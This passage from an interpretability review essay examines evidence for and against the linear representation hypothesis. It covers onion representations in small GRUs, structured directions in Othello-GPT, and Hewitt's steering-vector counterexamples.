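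They also varied how clearly a sentence specified the day, from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days. With an even split, the activation lay 21% to 27% closer to the centre but hardly any further from the nearest day's spoke. This is close to Olah's example of an ambiguous Monday, and it supports the idea that scaling represents a feature's intensity. It makes the weekdays look more like seven one-dimensional features that happen to form a circle, although days are discrete and a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

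### A network that stores order as size

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and store all retained information in a single vector. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the length of the vector.

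A toy version has two symbols, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first, second and third places. The sequence "b, a, b" becomes

$$1 \cdot b + 0.1 \cdot a + 0.01 \cdot b = (0.1,\ 1.01)$$

The second number is largest, so the network outputs $b$. It then subtracts $b$ at full scale, which leaves $(0.1, 0.01)$. Now $a$ is largest, and subtracting $0.1 \cdot a$ leaves only the last $b$. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. No linear probe can detect whether the second symbol is $a$. The first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when it is, and 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 when it isn't, so no threshold separates the two groups. The second coordinate adds no information, since the two always add up to 1.11.

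To find out which code each network used, the researchers tried to change symbols in its memory by three methods. In one, they looked for a separate set of directions for each place in the sequence, and in another, for each pair of neighbouring symbols. In the third, the onion method, they added the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the chosen place. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

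| Size of the memory vector | Directions for each place | Directions for each pair | Onion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The two smallest networks refute the "all" version of the hypothesis. They also contradict the idea that a vector's length represents a feature's intensity, since a shorter vector in these networks means "later" rather than "less certain". They don't contradict the "some" version, which the larger networks support. Csordás and colleagues note that onion representations suit memories that a network reads in a fixed order, and that nobody knows whether they are useful in more realistic tasks.

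The table bears directly on Nanda's caveat about capacity, though it doesn't change the finding that Othello-GPT's board is linear. The GRUs had to store 270 combinations of symbol and position. With 64 dimensions they used an onion representation, and with 512 they used separate directions. Othello-GPT also has 512 dimensions, for a board that needs far fewer. Even alfredclwong's smaller network had 256 for a 6 by 6 board that needs about 68. Training Othello networks with progressively narrower residual streams would show whether the board stays linear when dimensions are scarce. The outcome isn't obvious, because a transformer can't peel off the onion's layers in a loop as a GRU can, but Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes.

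The last column also shows that the onion method works on the largest networks, although these have separate directions for each place. Csordás and colleagues think it succeeds there by imitating the way those networks gradually close off parts of their memory. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish that the network stores information in the form the edit assumes. In Othello-GPT, the evidence for directions also includes a linear probe that reads the board and neurons that take their input along the same directions.

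### Directions built from shared parts

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT's directions share structure. Because their probe is itself linear, this finding doesn't count against any of those directions. It does undermine the view of a network as an unordered collection of unrelated directions, in which "mine on C4" is no more related to "mine on C5" than to anything else.

This matters for the "all" version when researchers take it to mean that a list of directions is enough to explain how a network works. Lee and colleagues suggest that directions may be projections of something more structured. They give the example of a transformer that Bai and colleagues (2025) trained to multiply. A linear probe can read off each digit along its own direction, so a list of ten directions would be accurate. But it would omit that the ten digits together form a pentagonal prism, whose layout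 reflects whether a digit is odd or even and its remainder after division by five.

### One vector, four behaviours

The most direct challenge to Olah's two conditions came in November 2026, in Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change what it writes. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ such that adding $\alpha_i v$ steered the model towards task $i$ alone, where one of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of what it represents, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour rather than a different one.

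In a second experiment, Hewitt found vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ that each steered the model toward a different task, while their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced the first two behaviours together.

It is easy to see how a network could respond this way. Let $z$ be the strength of the added vector, and let a later layer compute

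$$\text{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z-1) + \text{ReLU}(z-2)$$

The result is 1 at $z = 1$ and 0 at $z = 2$ and $z = 3$. Replacing $z$ with $z - 1$ gives a response only at strength 2. Each task needs only a few hidden units, so any network with hidden layers could in principle contain such a path. Hewitt shows that gradient descent can find vectors with this effect in common language models, for ordinary steering goals.

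Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that it is about the features a network uses, and that a vector optimised to behave strangely may not be one of them. Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to regard vectors from sparse autoencoders or averaged activations as more natural, since vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples. Hewitt's reply is fair about steering, but the hypothesis has always been about how networks represent things in ordinary operation, and in ordinary operation Gupta and colleagues' ambiguous weekdays did scale as Olah expected.

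Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, so the hypothesis still stands if it claims only that some features are linear. The experiments count against the claim that all features are linear, if that includes every vector that steers a model. They also weaken the case for using a vector's effect at one strength to predict its effect at another.

Two other 2026 studies point to similar problems with steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the fact that the same vector can work on one input and fail on the next, which a single global direction doesn't explain. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features and found the matching feature among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The poor match may be due to the autoencoders rather than the directions.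 In Othello-GPT, sparse autoencoders seldom produce a single feature that matches a square's label, even though a linear probe reads the labels almost perfectly.

These experiments don't apply to the main Othello evidence, because the probe reads activations from ordinary games, with nothing added. They are more relevant to the edits, in which Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding vectors. The edits produced almost no errors, which supports the idea that features combine by addition. Work on Othello-GPT has hardly tested the idea that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity, because a disc is either there or not, and because Lee and colleagues tried many strengths for each position.

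Repeating Hewitt's search on Othello-GPT would test whether a linear code can coexist with a single vector that flips four different squares at four strengths. If gradient descent found such a vector, the two could evidently coexist, and finding similar vectors in language models would be only weak evidence against the "most" version of the hypothesis. If the search failed, the difference between Othello-GPT and language models would need explaining.

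### How researchers cite the Othello result

Researchers still cite Othello-GPT as evidence for linear representations. Olah's 2024 note refers to "the Li-Nanda exchange" as familiar support for the hypothesis. It argues that the exchange still counts as evidence if features can have several dimensions, because probing for a property chosen in advance only requires that property to have a direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) list the Othello result, along with results on the truth of statements and the latitude and longitude of places, among the findings that inspired the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues (2026) call the Othello result some of the earliest evidence for linear representations in transformers.

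Researchers also use the same network as a warning. Lee and colleagues use it as an example of how a set of accurate directions can hide a richer structure. Garg (2026) uses the failed black-and-white probe to warn against taking accuracy figures at face value, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the nonlinear probes to warn against powerful decoders. Nanda and colleagues had already warned in 2023 about "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seemed sensible labels to the people who chose them, but for a while that choice made a linear code look nonlinear.
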